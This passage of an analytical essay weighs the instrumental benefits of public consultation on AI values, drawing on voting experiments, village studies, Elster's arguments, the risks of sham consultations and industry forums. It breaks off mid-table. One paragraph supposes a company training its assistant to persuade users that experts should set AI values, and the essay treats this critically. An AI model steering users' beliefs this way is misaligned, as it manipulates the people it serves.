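
The researchers then ran a new experiment in which the people without a say never voted. They asked 216 students at the University of York in England to add up sets of five two-digit numbers for 20 minutes, with the internet available as a distraction. The pay was either a flat £8 or 25 pence for each correct answer. Some groups of three voted on how all their members would be paid, and the computer chose for the others.

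Groups that voted for payment by results solved 6.8 more sums per person than groups on which the computer imposed it, but this gap overstates the effect of voting because students who were good at sums tended to vote for payment by results. After correcting for this, the difference was 3.5 sums on a base of 41, too small to distinguish from zero. With so few students, the study could have missed a modest effect. The journal version of *The democracy effect* (2024) reports the same two results.

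The researchers suggest that a vote matters when people's best choice depends on what others will do. In the game with the fine, knowing that the group had chosen it may have made students more confident in their partners. A student adding numbers for her own pay has no partner to worry about. The researchers point to an experiment by Mellizo, Carpenter and Matthews in which each worker's pay depended on the others' work, and voting on the pay scheme raised productivity. Kamei and Tabero (2025), however, count that experiment among several in which voting had no strong effect on work. In their own experiment, reported in *Free riding, democracy, and sacrifice in the workplace*, some teams voted on a policy that made shirking less rewarding. Those teams produced more per minute of work than teams for which the computer decided, whether or not they got the policy. They also shirked more, but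 their total output was no lower.

If the suggestion is right, having a say could strengthen some AI rules more than others. A school class that votes for its AI tutor to give hints but not answers resembles the players in the game with the fine. Each pupil has less reason to hold back if she suspects that her classmates are getting full answers, and a shared decision may reassure her. Someone alone, trying to get round an assistant's refusal, is more like the student with the sums. His choice doesn't depend on what others do, so there is less reason to think that a vote on the refusal would have changed his behaviour.

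The pharmacist's case is in between. Her access depends on other people's honesty, but she will never meet them, and nothing they see her do will affect how they behave.

### Votes that did nothing or backfired

In many laboratory experiments, people cooperate more under rules they have voted for. Markussen and Tyran (2023) reviewed this work in *Is There a Dividend of Democracy?* and concluded that the benefit occurs in many settings but not reliably. Many other experiments found no clear effect, and some found a negative one.

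They describe three ways in which a vote can seem to increase cooperation. Cooperative people may sort themselves into groups with good rules, which is the selection effect. Voting for a rule can also signal to others that you probably intend to keep it, and people who cooperate with cooperators respond. A say may also motivate people directly, by making the rule feel like their own. Kamei makes the same division in *Democracy and resilient pro-social behavioral change* and calls the direct effect the "democracy premium". Only this direct effect needs people to have a real say. Neighbours could, for example, signal that they will keep a rule by signing a public pledge.

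Several of the failures in the review matter for a company with users all over the world. In an experiment by Gallier, voting on a mild penalty made its supporters contribute more to a common fund and the outvoted minority contribute less by about as much, so the group gained nothing. An experiment in Switzerland had found that people contribute more under a penalty they voted for, but when Vollan and colleagues repeated it in China, people cooperated more under an imposed rule. Jensen and Markussen found that voting had a much stronger benefit in groups of two or four than in groups of ten, because people in a small group learn more from one person's vote. Markussen and Tyran add that researchers know little about whether the benefit holds in large electorates.

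A vote among 100 million users would therefore take place under conditions very different from those in which researchers have found the effect. A vote on a divisive question, such as how an assistant should talk about religion, would also leave tens of millions of people on the losing side.

### Roads and wells in Indonesia

Villages are much larger than laboratory groups, and their decisions have lasting consequences. In *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, Olken (2010) studied 49 Indonesian villages that were due to receive money for local projects such as roads, sanitation and water supplies. The villages were in East Java, North Sumatra and Sulawesi, according to *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods in Indonesia*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that supports field experiments. Olken randomly assigned villages to choose their projects either at the usual meetings of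 representatives or by direct vote. About 80% of villagers took part in the votes, roughly twenty times the usual attendance at meetings.

Villagers who could vote on the projects were much more satisfied than those in villages that held meetings. They knew more about the project, thought it would benefit them more, and said they were more willing to contribute to it. Some evidence suggested that projects chosen by women went to poorer areas when villages voted, but otherwise the two groups of villages ended up with similar projects. Olken concludes that direct participation can greatly increase satisfaction and legitimacy even when it hardly changes the decision.

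This is about as good an example of participatory effects as an instrumentalist could find. In the sum for G, ΔQ was small and the gain to participants was large. Because Olken assigned the villages by lottery, the gain can't be due to some villages being keen and others indifferent.

Satisfaction has value to the villagers whatever the quality of the project. Their higher estimate of its benefits, however, is a belief that could be wrong. If two villages get equally good roads but rate them differently, at least one must be misjudging its road. The vote may have corrected people who undervalued their road, or it may have led them to overvalue it. Their greater willingness to contribute is also self-reported, and they may contribute less than they say they will.

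The study compared a vote with a meeting of representatives, so both sets of villages had some local say. A vote might make a larger difference at a company that currently consults nobody. But villagers know one another and walk on the road they chose, and nearly all of them could vote. Users of an AI system share little except the system, and each would have far less influence on the result. The vote also taught villagers about the project, and a company could do some of that without a vote by explaining its values well.

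### Accepting a decision one opposed

People easily comply with decisions they like, so a more revealing test of a process is whether it helps the losers accept the result. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *AI and Collective Decisions* with 181 people in the United States, recruited through an online research platform. The participants voted on three proposals about work: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and a strong preference for domestic applicants over foreign ones. The researchers then told every participant that the decision had gone against their vote.

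The participants were in four groups. One group first spent about 45 minutes talking to an AI interviewer about their lives and their views on work. A second saw a display of other participants, arranged by how strongly they supported the proposal, and could read and listen to extracts in which those people described their own experience. A third group had both the interview and the display, and the fourth had neither.

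People who saw the display trusted the outcome more, by 0.71 standard deviations, which would put the average person in that group above about three-quarters of those who did not see it. They also better understood how the decision was made and said they were more willing to abide by it, though the gain in willingness was smaller, at 0.34 standard deviations, and fell just short of statistical significance. Their support for the policies themselves hardly changed.

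The interview made people feel heard but did not clearly raise their trust. It also seemed to weaken the benefit of the display, which raised trust much less among people who had done the interview. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested and so took the defeat harder. One interviewee who had not seen the display said of a proposal that passed, "When it went my way... they must have listened".

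In this experiment, trust rose when people could see the reasons and experiences of those who disagreed with them, but not when the process gathered more of their own opinions. Everyone voted, so the researchers could not measure the effect of voting itself. Showing people these reasons and experiences is close to a substitute for giving them a say, since an AI company could show its users recordings of people explaining why they want an assistant to be more or less careful even if no one outside the company had a part in the decision.

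The experiment also shows that a process can gain people's trust without deserving it, as this one did. The researchers chose which profiles to show so that the display matched the result they had planned, and a supporter of the higher minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it. One participant suspected that the percentages were not real. Hearing their own recording persuaded them that the people in the display were genuine, which was true, but the researchers had still settled the result in advance. Someone running a sham participation exercise, which people believe has influence but which changes nothing, would hope to gain the same kind of trust.

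### People who only hear about it

The students, villagers and online volunteers in these experiments either could vote or had a rule imposed on their own group. But most people affected by an AI company's consultation would be onlookers, and the term for non-participants (M × h) depends largely on how those onlookers react.

Researchers usually ask onlookers whether a decision seems legitimate to them. The onlookers' opinions may differ from an instrumentalist's, but they are still useful to the instrumentalist because opinions about legitimacy may influence whether people comply.

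*Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 1,309 people in Ireland, varying whether policymakers followed a mini-public's non-binding recommendations. Hearing about the mini-public made people see the decision as more legitimate, but mostly when policymakers followed the recommendations. Real governments often ignore mini-publics, so a survey that describes only those whose recommendations were followed will overstate the benefit. The same caution applies to People Powered's claim that assemblies consistently raise trust among people who merely learn of them. The effect on trust can be doubtful even among participants, as the inconclusive results from Lisbon show.

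Onlookers also care about who took part. In another survey experiment, with 1,308 people, even a slightly unrepresentative membership substantially reduced the gain in perceived legitimacy, and larger departures could eliminate it. An AI company would find it hard to assemble a representative group, because its users live in many countries and the people who accept an invitation will be unusually interested in AI. Critics could easily point out who was missing.

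When a government adopts an assembly's recommendation, onlookers who already wanted that policy may approve of the process only because they like the result. The reactions of people who dislike the policy are better evidence of whether the process itself earns trust. Fulay and colleagues found that a process can win some trust from people who lost, but those people had voted and listened to the other side, which onlookers seldom do. In Gallier's experiment, the outvoted minority cooperated less after a vote, so onlookers who dislike an assembly's advice may not accept it just because ordinary people gave it.

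Other kinds of consultation besides an assembly might also reassure the public. Graham (2026) observes that researchers know little about how mini-publics affect the wider public compared with other sources of advice policymakers routinely use, such as experts, public meetings, written consultations, polls and interest groups. An instrumentalist needs that comparison, because Microsoft's six-week written consultation costs less than flying 1,000 people to a hall. If onlookers find the two about equally reassuring, choosing the assembly over the written consultation adds nothing to h.

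The Irish result also implies that an AI company would have to adopt the assembly's recommendations, at least most of the time, to gain onlookers' trust. The company could then no longer assume that its AI's values would be the same as without public involvement, and a small change in those values, across 100 million users, could outweigh the trust gained.

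## Whether these benefits can be the reason to involve the public

An AI company might consult outsiders only because it hopes that participants will learn something, users will trust it more and people will follow its rules more willingly, without expecting the values themselves to improve. Some critics think this reason defeats itself, because people get the benefits only when they take part for other reasons. Others think it would also justify faking the consultation, since a convincing fake might have the same effects. Some of the effects may also depend on beliefs rejected by instrumentalists, who value participation only for its results.

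### Elster's chess player

In *The Market and the Forum* (1986), the political theorist Jon Elster describes a tradition from Mill to Pateman that finds the main point of politics in its good effects on the people who take part. He thinks this view tends to defeat itself, because political work can be highly satisfying only for people with a serious purpose beyond that satisfaction. Elster calls the benefits "essentially by-products", meaning that they disappear when anyone makes them the main purpose of the activity, much as trying hard to fall asleep keeps people awake.

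Elster gives the example of a chess player who claims to play for elegance, not to win. He thinks this player is fooling himself, because one can win elegantly but not lose elegantly. Another example is an artist who comes to care more about the process than the finished work, and who values the work's defects as reminders of his struggle. Elster thinks we have no reason to be interested in what this artist makes.

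Elster's political example is the historian E. P. Thompson, who was asked whether a rally in Trafalgar Square would have any impact. Thompson replied that this wasn't really the point, because the rally showed that democracy was alive and gave people self-respect. "Chartism was terribly good for the Chartists," he added, "although they never got the Charter." The Chartists were British working people who campaigned in the 1830s and 1840s for all men to have the vote. Elster answers that no Chartist would have called the prospect of success beside the point. He argues that they struggled seriously because they believed they might win, and that their self-respect came from the struggle.

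The objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People gain the educative benefits of politics only if they engage in it seriously.
2. To engage in it seriously, they must aim at something other than those benefits, such as a good decision.
3. If an institution exists mainly to provide the benefits, its participants will not have such an aim.
4. So an institution that exists mainly to provide the benefits will fail to provide them.

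The claim that people must aim at something else is truer of some benefits than of others. People take evening classes to learn, and they do learn. A member of a debating society may argue for motions she doesn't believe in to become a better speaker. Elster could reply that she is also trying to beat the other side, which gives her an independent goal. But that goal can be quite artificial. If a company offered a prize for the best draft of an AI constitution and never used any of the drafts, the contestants would still work hard and learn a lot. They need a goal they take seriously, but it doesn't have to be influence over a real AI system.

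Self-respect supports Elster's argument better. Someone who joins an assembly to think better of herself has to do something there that deserves respect, such as persuading a sceptic or finding the flaw in a popular proposal, and she can't do either while thinking mainly about how she feels.

### The designer's reason and the participant's reason

The third premise fails to distinguish the organizer's reasons from the participants' reasons. A school might start a chess club to teach its pupils patience. The pupils play to win, and they become more patient because they are trying to win. Neither the school nor the pupils are confused. A company could likewise set up an assembly for the good it will do the members, while the members concentrate on writing good values.

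Elster partly allows for this. He distinguishes justifying a constitution before it exists from evaluating it later and from a distance. Tocqueville could sensibly praise American democracy for its side effects because he was an outside observer of a system that already existed. Elster grants that a constitution's framers may secretly have such effects in mind, but he thinks they "cannot coherently invoke them in public".

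That claim seems too strong. The school can print its reason in the prospectus without spoiling the chess club, because pupils who read it will still want to win their games. A judge can tell jurors that many people learn from jury service, and they will still have a defendant's case to decide. The teacher would spoil the club by declaring every game a draw, since the pupils would then have no reason to play well.

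Elster's objection is therefore strongest where the designers' purpose changes the activity itself. If a company's staff think the public has nothing to add to the values, they have no reason of their own to care what an assembly decides. They may plan a pleasant weekend, steer participants away from arguments, and ignore the recommendations. The participants are likely to notice and stop trying. Such a company has to bind itself in advance to take the result seriously.

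However, participants don't all have to start with the right motive. Elster discusses a different theory, which he associates with the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, that public debate makes people's preferences less selfish. On this theory, people have to argue in terms of the common good, and over time they come to care about it rather than just pretending to. Elster doubts how far this goes, since people can also find sincere arguments for whatever arrangement benefits them. But if it happens at all, someone who joins an assembly for the fee, or to improve herself, may become absorbed in the question once she has to defend an answer.

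It follows that an AI company must put something real at stake, though it can be quite small. For example, a company might be unsure what its assistant should do when an adult asks about fasting for religious reasons. The assistant could always add a medical warning, add one only if the user mentions an illness, or ask whether the user wants one. If the company thinks all three are defensible, it can let 200 people choose and promise to adopt their choice. The participants then really do decide, even though the company estimates that ΔQ is close to zero.

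The weakness of this arrangement is that the company chooses the question and the possible answers. Elster notes that social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, usually takes the options as given and so does not address manipulation of the agenda, but real participants have to deal with it. If a company keeps its hard questions to itself and asks the public about the assistant's tone of voice, people will reasonably conclude that little is at stake.

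### A consultation that changes nothing

Elster's argument requires the participants to believe that something is at stake, which isn't quite the same as something being at stake. The Chartists would have struggled just as seriously if Parliament had secretly resolved never to give in. A company might therefore get all the benefits from sham participation. The objection to instrumentalism runs:

1. Participatory effects come from what people believe about their influence.
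2. A sham can produce the same beliefs as a real consultation.
3. If two processes have equally good effects, an instrumentalist has no reason to prefer one to the other, and if one is cheaper she should prefer that one.
4. So an instrumentalist should sometimes prefer the sham.

Some experiments support the idea that people value a say even when it has no influence. In a 1990 study by the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, students worked towards a goal that the experimenter set. Some students gave their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some gave it afterwards, and some had no chance to. Those who spoke too late to change the goal still judged the procedure fairer than those who never spoke did, though less fair than those who spoke in time did.

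People may not even need to speak to see a procedure as fair. In *Action or opportunity*, a laboratory experiment with 100 undergraduates, the opportunity to speak predicted how fair students thought the procedure was, but actually speaking did not. If the same is true of AI users, a company could seem fairer by adding a comment form that hardly anyone fills in. Surveys of governments don't settle whether influence has to be real either. The OECD's *Political voice, barriers to participation and implications for trust in government* (2026) calls political voice a key driver of trust in public institutions, but it examines how people perceive their influence, and a convincing sham would improve that perception too.

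The students who spoke too late in the 1990 experiment knew that the experimenter had already set the goal, but they still valued being heard. A company could get this benefit honestly by telling users that it has made its decision and would still like to know what they think. So this benefit is a weak reason to give people real influence and no reason to deceive them. Deception could add only the further gain that comes from people thinking they spoke in time to affect the decision.

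### What happens when people find out

People may also discover a sham, which would put that gain at risk. Folger (1987), in *Distributive and Procedural Justice in the Workplace*, offers a theory of when people resent an outcome rather than just dislike it. In this theory, they resent it most when they can imagine a better one and someone's improper conduct seems to have prevented it.

Folger borrows a story from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which Mr. Crane and Mr. Tees share a limousine to the airport and arrive 30 minutes late for separate flights. Mr. Crane's plane left on time, but Mr. Tees's was delayed and left only five minutes before he got there. Asked who was more upset, 96% of people said Mr. Tees, who can more easily imagine catching his flight. Folger adds that if the driver had taken a wrong turn, Mr. Tees could also feel that someone had wronged him.

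In a 1983 experiment by Folger and his colleagues, people lost a competition for a reward under a procedure that the researchers had made hard to justify. Those who believed a fair procedure would have given them the reward were significantly more resentful than those who believed they would have lost under a fair one too.

On this theory, the most dangerous sham is one in which participants come close to changing something. If 95% of an assembly agreed on a sentence that the company could have added in an afternoon, they can easily imagine the company adding it, even if they aren't certain it would have. Folger quotes a friend who was denied tenure and thought his university had judged him by flawed criteria. The friend claimed only that better criteria would have improved his chances. Members of a sham assembly could say the same with better reason, since they never had the chance they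 thought they had.

The experiment may understate their anger, though. The researchers used a bad procedure to decide who got a reward, whereas the organizers of a sham also waste people's time and lie to them about why they are there. Participants whose proposals would have failed anyway could still resent that.

Folger also thinks that people judge a procedure by the results it typically produces. If a company's consultation were exposed as a sham, people would therefore think less of consultations in general, including honest ones at other companies, and they would stop contributing to any they thought were for show. The company that ran the sham may never suffer from this damage, but an instrumentalist has to count it because she cares about everyone's outcomes.

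### The odds of exposure

The invented exercise in which 1,000 people help a company write its values shows how these risks combine. Its benefits were 15,000 good days and its cost was 4,000, so G was 11,000. A sham that looks the same from outside costs only 3,000, because nobody has to work out how to change the document. If nobody ever discovers the sham, it has the same benefits, so its G is 12,000.

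Now suppose a former employee reveals the truth. The participants' gains vanish, and each ends up three good days worse off than if the company had never invited them, which makes −3,000. The scandal reaches five million people, who each lose a hundredth of a good day through worry and disappointment, which makes −50,000. After the cost of 3,000, G is −56,000. The expected value of the sham depends on the chance of exposure:

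| Chance of exposure | Expected G of the sham | G of the real exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12,000 | 11,000 |
| 1% | 11,320 | 11,000 |
| 5% | 8,600 | 11,000 |
| 10% | 5,200 | 11,000 |
| 20% | −1,600 | 11,000 |

On these figures, a sham consultation is better than a real one only if the chance of exposure is below about 1.5%, but even at 10% it is better than consulting nobody. The risk of exposure is therefore a good argument for holding a real consultation, but a weaker argument against a sham when the company refuses to hold a real one.

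The comparison also changes if public influence would make the values slightly worse. Suppose each of 100 million users would lose a ten-thousandth of a good day. The total loss is then 10,000 good days, which lowers the G of the real exercise to 1,000. The sham avoids this loss, so it now does better unless the chance of exposure is above about 16%. The companies most tempted to run a sham are therefore the ones most confident that they can write good values alone.

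Such a company would probably also underestimate its chance of getting caught. Dozens of employees might know that the assembly had no influence, and any of them could reveal it after leaving or falling out with a manager. If the chance of exposure is 3% a year, it reaches about 26% over ten years. The sham's expected G is then about −5,900, assuming late exposure does as much damage as early exposure.

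### What a sham can and cannot give people

A sham exercise can teach people as much as a real one, provided that the briefings, experts and disagreements are genuine. Participants would keep most of this knowledge after learning that the exercise was a sham. A sham can also make people feel heard and raise their self-respect, at least until they find out.

It cannot improve the values or catch the company's mistakes. It also cannot give anyone a part in a decision, so on Latham's view participants would feel they had agency without having it.

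External efficacy is harmful when it is false. A woman who believes the company listens may write to it when its assistant gives her son dangerous advice, and wait for a reply. If she had known how little the company listens to outsiders, she might have gone straight to a regulator or a newspaper.

Trust is a harder case, since a sham consultation could do good by reassuring people who trust a safe assistant too little. But a company willing to fake a consultation may also be willing to hide a fault in the assistant, and people who trust the company because of the sham will be slower to suspect the fault.

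Proceduralists can say that a sham wrongs people even if nobody ever finds out. Instrumentalists can't say this in the same way, but many of them think that a person's life goes worse if she is deceived about important parts of it, even if she never learns the truth. This harm is an outcome in the strict sense, because people can be deceived about their achievements without any consultation, for instance by flattering friends. In the first invented case, the undiscovered sham was only 1,000 good days ahead of the real exercise, so its advantage disappears if the deception makes each participant lose one good day. When public influence makes the values slightly worse, the sham is 11,000 good days ahead, and each participant would have to lose 11 to cancel that out. It is hard to believe that being wrong about one weekend's work is that bad for anyone.

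An instrumentalist therefore has good grounds to condemn most shams, but not every possible one. Anyone who finds that wrong has a reason to accept at least some proceduralism about honesty, though not necessarily about who should decide.

### When the benefits depend on a belief in a right to a say

Honest exercises raise a different problem. Part of their effect on trust and self-respect may depend on people's moral beliefs:

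1. Having a say makes some people trust a company more, or respect themselves more, because they believe the company owes them a say.
2. Instrumentalists think a company owes people a say only if giving them one has the best results.
3. So part of the instrumentalist's case for public input rests on a belief that she thinks is false.

The usual reply is that a person can give weight to the effects of a belief without sharing it. A hospital may release bodies quickly to families whose religion requires prompt burial, whatever its managers believe, because a delay would distress the families.

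The objection also applies to only some of the benefits. People who learn about AI in an assembly do so regardless of what they think they are owed. Dal Bó's students cooperated more under a fine they had voted for, but that may be because they became more confident in their partners.

Where a benefit does depend on the belief, an instrumentalist has to consider changing the belief instead of consulting people. An AI company is unusually well placed to do this, because it could train its assistant to say, whenever the subject came up, that experts are the right people to set an AI system's values. If millions of users came to agree, they would no longer mind being excluded, and the company would save the cost of an assembly.

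Elster uses the fable of the fox and the grapes to explain why we shouldn't take preferences of this kind at face value. The fox decides that the grapes are sour because he is sure he will never get them. If we judge only by his preferences, keeping the grapes from him does him no harm. But Elster thinks it is hard to justify withholding them with a preference that the withholding caused. Users who stop wanting a say after years without one are in the fox's position, and so, arguably, are users whose assistant talked them out of wanting one.

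An instrumentalist can refuse to count contentment that arises in this way, but she then needs a standard for which preferences count. Elster admits he can't give a positive definition of an autonomous preference, and instead lists processes that undermine autonomy, including adaptation to what is possible, conformity, and unreasonable resistance to novelty. Some people's belief that a company owes them a say may also come from conformity or habit, so the same standard could exclude some of the resentment that supports public input.

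### A theory that works best when few people believe it

If an instrumentalist convinced everyone that people have a right to a say only when it improves the results, she might make the world worse by her own standard, because the benefits of participation depend on what people believe.

Justifying public involvement by its benefits can undermine those benefits, depending on how having a say helps people. Suppose a company consults the public, and a million onlookers each gain a hundredth of a good day because they are proud to be treated as people with a right to decide. If they then read a book defending this justification and stop believing they have that right, they lose their pride, and the total benefit falls by 10,000 good days. In that case, consultation does the most good when few people accept the theory used to justify it.

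But the gain might instead be relief from resentment. Before reading the book, the onlookers felt insulted when the company decided alone, and the consultation removed the insult. After reading it, they don't feel insulted, so the company can skip the consultation and they lose nothing. The theory therefore still works when everyone accepts it.

Many experiments can't show whether having a say pleases people or lacking one upsets them, because they only compare people who have a say with people who don't. Researchers could add a third group who never think about having a say, for example because their instructions don't mention it. If the people with a say are happier than this group, having a say has a benefit of its own.

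### Whether a company could state its reason openly

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if making its principle public would defeat its purpose. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick took nearly the opposite view in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He thought it could sometimes be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly, and that utilitarians might then have to keep this opinion fairly quiet too. Bernard Williams later called this "Government House" utilitarianism, after the residences of colonial governors, because a small elite acts on a theory that it hides from the people it governs. A company that consults its users for reasons it could never tell them can be criticized in the same way.

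One can apply Kant's test by imagining the reason printed on the invitation. Nobody would object if a company wrote, "You may notice things we have missed, and we expect you will find the work interesting."

A company that cares only about participatory effects would have to write something colder: "We think we could write good values without you. But many people want a say, and it matters to them, so you will decide this question and we will adopt your answer." Some people would take offence, and the company might lose part of the benefit, but giving this reason does not defeat the purpose of the invitation. People often consult a friend about a shared plan because they know that being asked matters to her, and she can know this is the reason without minding. So Elster's claim that designers cannot coherently mention side effects in public fails when the participants really do decide.

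A company might hold a sham consultation so that people believe they are changing its system's values and therefore trust the company. This works only if the company hides its reason from them.

Instrumentalists don't have to accept Kant's test as a basic principle, but they have good grounds for holding companies to it. Outsiders can't correct a mistake in reasoning they never see. They also can't tell a well-meaning company with secret reasons from a cynical one, since both would issue the same invitation. A general rule that companies must state why they are consulting people, and what the answers can change, would make both mistakes and shams easier to detect. In rare cases the rule might prevent a harmless deception that would have done some good, and Sidgwick would have wanted to make an exception for them. But the company would decide whether its own case qualified, and it would have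 the most to gain from deciding that it did.

An instrumentalist can therefore keep her theory and still reject secret justifications by companies. She might privately think that the public would be happier if fewer people read her book, but a company has a much weaker excuse for keeping its reasons secret, because it has power over users who cannot inspect most of its decisions.

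## How large the effects of public input into AI values could be

A company could consult the public honestly, explain its reasons, and still do too little good to justify the cost. Since 2023 several AI companies have asked members of the public how their systems should behave. The organisers mostly measured what participants wanted, and only sometimes measured how taking part changed them.

### What the exercises measured

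Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, ran the most direct test of public influence, described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI, because including them had produced poor data in a pilot. The participants used Polis, a website where people propose statements and vote on each other's, to contribute 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes.

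The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant or offensive entries, which left 275 statements. To choose among these, they sorted the participants into two groups by voting pattern. They then estimated the probability that a random member of each group would agree with a statement, and multiplied the two probabilities, which favours statements that neither group dislikes. A statement that 90% of each group supports scores 0.81, while one that everybody in the first group and 60% of the second support scores 0.60, below the cut-off of about 0.72.

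Huang and colleagues trained one model on the resulting document and another on the constitution Anthropic had written for Claude. The model trained on the public's document showed less bias across nine social dimensions and did equally well in tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. This is unusually good evidence on decision quality (ΔQ), because the same company trained both models and they differed mainly in the source of their values. But less bias does not prove that the public's document was better overall. The paper's listed contributions all concern the method and the models, so they include no estimate of g, the average gain to a participant.

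OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts that the company chose because people might disagree about the best answer. Participants ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to its Model Spec, and the model's rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

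OpenAI adopted some of the changes that these disagreements suggested, deferred others and set some aside. It calls greater legitimacy a key goal, but an agreement rate does not show whether anyone now thinks OpenAI has more right to decide. Participants never read the Model Spec, and OpenAI did not check its final proposals with them, so a participant could have changed a rule without knowing it.

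Meta came closer to measuring the effects of participation. In October 2023 it brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States for a weekend of online discussion about how chatbots should behave. They read briefing material, talked in small groups by video and questioned experts. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues surveyed them before and after, and reported the results in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2024). The survey included a question about what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate", or present something false as fact.

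| Share of participants, before → after | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew what a hallucination is | 25% → 33% | 40% → 60% | 29% → 46% | 34% → 50% |
| Had used ChatGPT or something similar | 62% → 74% | 62% → 69% | 64% → 74% | 60% → 71% |
| Thought AI has a positive impact | 78% → 82% | 56% → 61% | 66% → 75% | 50% → 54% |

Participants in Germany, Spain and the United States also improved on the other four knowledge questions. Those in Brazil improved on three and did slightly worse on one. The gains fit the wider finding that members of mini-publics learn about the issue they discuss.

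The forum also had a control group of 1,108 people who completed both surveys without attending. Chang and colleagues used it to check changes of opinion on the policy proposals, but their figures for knowledge, chatbot use and attitudes to AI cover only the participants. Some of those increases might have happened without the forum, since chatbots were spreading quickly in 2023. Only 39% of the people invited to the forum attended, whereas 74% of the control group completed the second survey, so the participants were probably keener than the control group and more likely to try a chatbot anyway.

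Participants' opinions on the policy proposals changed differently from the control group's in about 30 of nearly 150 comparisons, when chance alone would produce seven or eight. The largest difference was in Brazil, on whether a chatbot may use a person's past conversations without telling them. Support fell by 1.1 points more among participants than in the control group, from an average rating of about 5. This suggests that people changed their minds after discussion. That could improve the values a company chooses, but people don't necessarily benefit from changing their opinions about chatbots.

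Later forums have also focused on opinions. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) gives the results of a third Meta forum, held in October 2024, on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user. In November 2025, Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash jointly consulted 503 people in India and the United States. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) reports what these participants wanted, such as a chance to approve an agent's action before it becomes final.

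The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) applied the same method to AI wearables, such as smart glasses, with 319 participants in the United States. It used a control group to isolate changes of opinion. The method could also measure participatory effects. If both groups answered a few questions about their political confidence, self-respect and trust in the company before the event and a year later, the difference between the groups' changes would give a direct estimate of g.

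The closest existing measurement of efficacy comes from projects that OpenAI funded. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that two of the ten teams found that participants in a discussion of AI policy became more likely to think the public could help guide how AI behaves. But someone could believe this about the public while doubting that she has anything to add herself or that any company would listen.

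### Claims about trust and adoption

People who organise or advocate public exercises often say that they build trust. James Fishkin, who directs the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, said of the 2025 forum that "we're building trust", according to the lab's *People Shaping AI*. Kris Rose, who worked on Meta's forums before moving to IBM, predicts in *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026) that letting public concern shape AI will ease people's anxiety and boost adoption. Frazier warns in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026) that companies that ignore their "social license", roughly the public's willingness to let them operate, risk a mass movement against AI.

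Organisations that publish guidance on responsible AI make similar claims. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, read 56 documents from 29 such organisations, none of them private companies. Sixteen of the 29 gave greater public understanding and trust as a reason to involve the people a system affects.

Rose's most striking figure comes from Taiwan, where the government introduced online tools for consulting citizens, and trust rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020. But Taiwan also elected a new government in 2016 and did unusually well in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, and Rose himself says the tools came with changes in the government's values and communication. Without a similar country that made no such reforms to compare it with, nobody can tell how much of the 61-point rise came from consultation.

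Meta's 2023 forum gives some support to the claim about adoption, since the share of participants who had used a chatbot rose by 7 to 12 percentage points. But adoption benefits the company, and it counts toward G only as far as it makes users better off. For example, a chatbot's tax advice could save a user an accountant's fee, but it could also lead to a fine.

Agreement that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data also rose by over 11 points among participants in Spain and the United States. They apparently came to like AI more while learning about one of its faults, and people who know a tool's faults are more likely to benefit from using it.

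Developers seldom involve the public to build trust. When Kallina and colleagues surveyed 130 AI practitioners, 58% said they involved outsiders to understand their needs, and 14% to increase public trust. Only 4% involved the general public, although 28% said their system affected the public. The researchers recruited most of them through a paid survey panel, so the figures may not apply to the few companies that train the largest models.

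If public involvement raised adoption as much as Rose expects, more companies would probably pay for it out of self-interest. But managers may be wrong about what would benefit their companies. Or one company's consultation may make people trust AI in general, so that its competitors benefit without paying for it. In that case, a forum paid for by six companies makes more sense than one paid for by a single company.

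### An estimate for 1.2 billion users

OpenAI said in September 2026 that 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT every week. With so many users, one can estimate which terms of the sum matter most even though nobody has measured them well. Gains here are stated in dollars, so a gain of $1,000 is a benefit worth that much to the person who gets it.

Suppose that OpenAI invites 1,000 people to help set ChatGPT's default values, meaning how it behaves unless a user changes its settings. Suppose also that each participant gains a benefit worth $1,000, and that the exercise costs $2 million, including the participants' time. The $1,000 estimate is generous, because participants in such exercises reliably gain knowledge but often don't gain general political confidence, and many weekend courses cost less.

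The participants gain $1 million in total. Divided among 1.2 billion users, that is less than a tenth of a cent each.

A change in the defaults, by contrast, reaches every user. If it makes ChatGPT one cent a year better or worse for each of them, the total is $12 million a year. At $20 an hour, one cent is worth about two seconds of a person's time, so an extra two-second warning that every user reads once a year would take up about $12 million worth of time. US regulators commonly value a life at more than $10 million, so a warning that prevented a single death a year would be worth about as much as all that reading time. One cent per user is a small change, given how many conversations the defaults affect.

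The effect on onlookers depends on how many users hear of the exercise and how much each gains or loses from hearing of it. This table combines different assumptions, with all the amounts in millions of dollars:

| Assumptions | Participants | Onlookers | Defaults | Cost | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody hears of it; defaults no better or worse | +1 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
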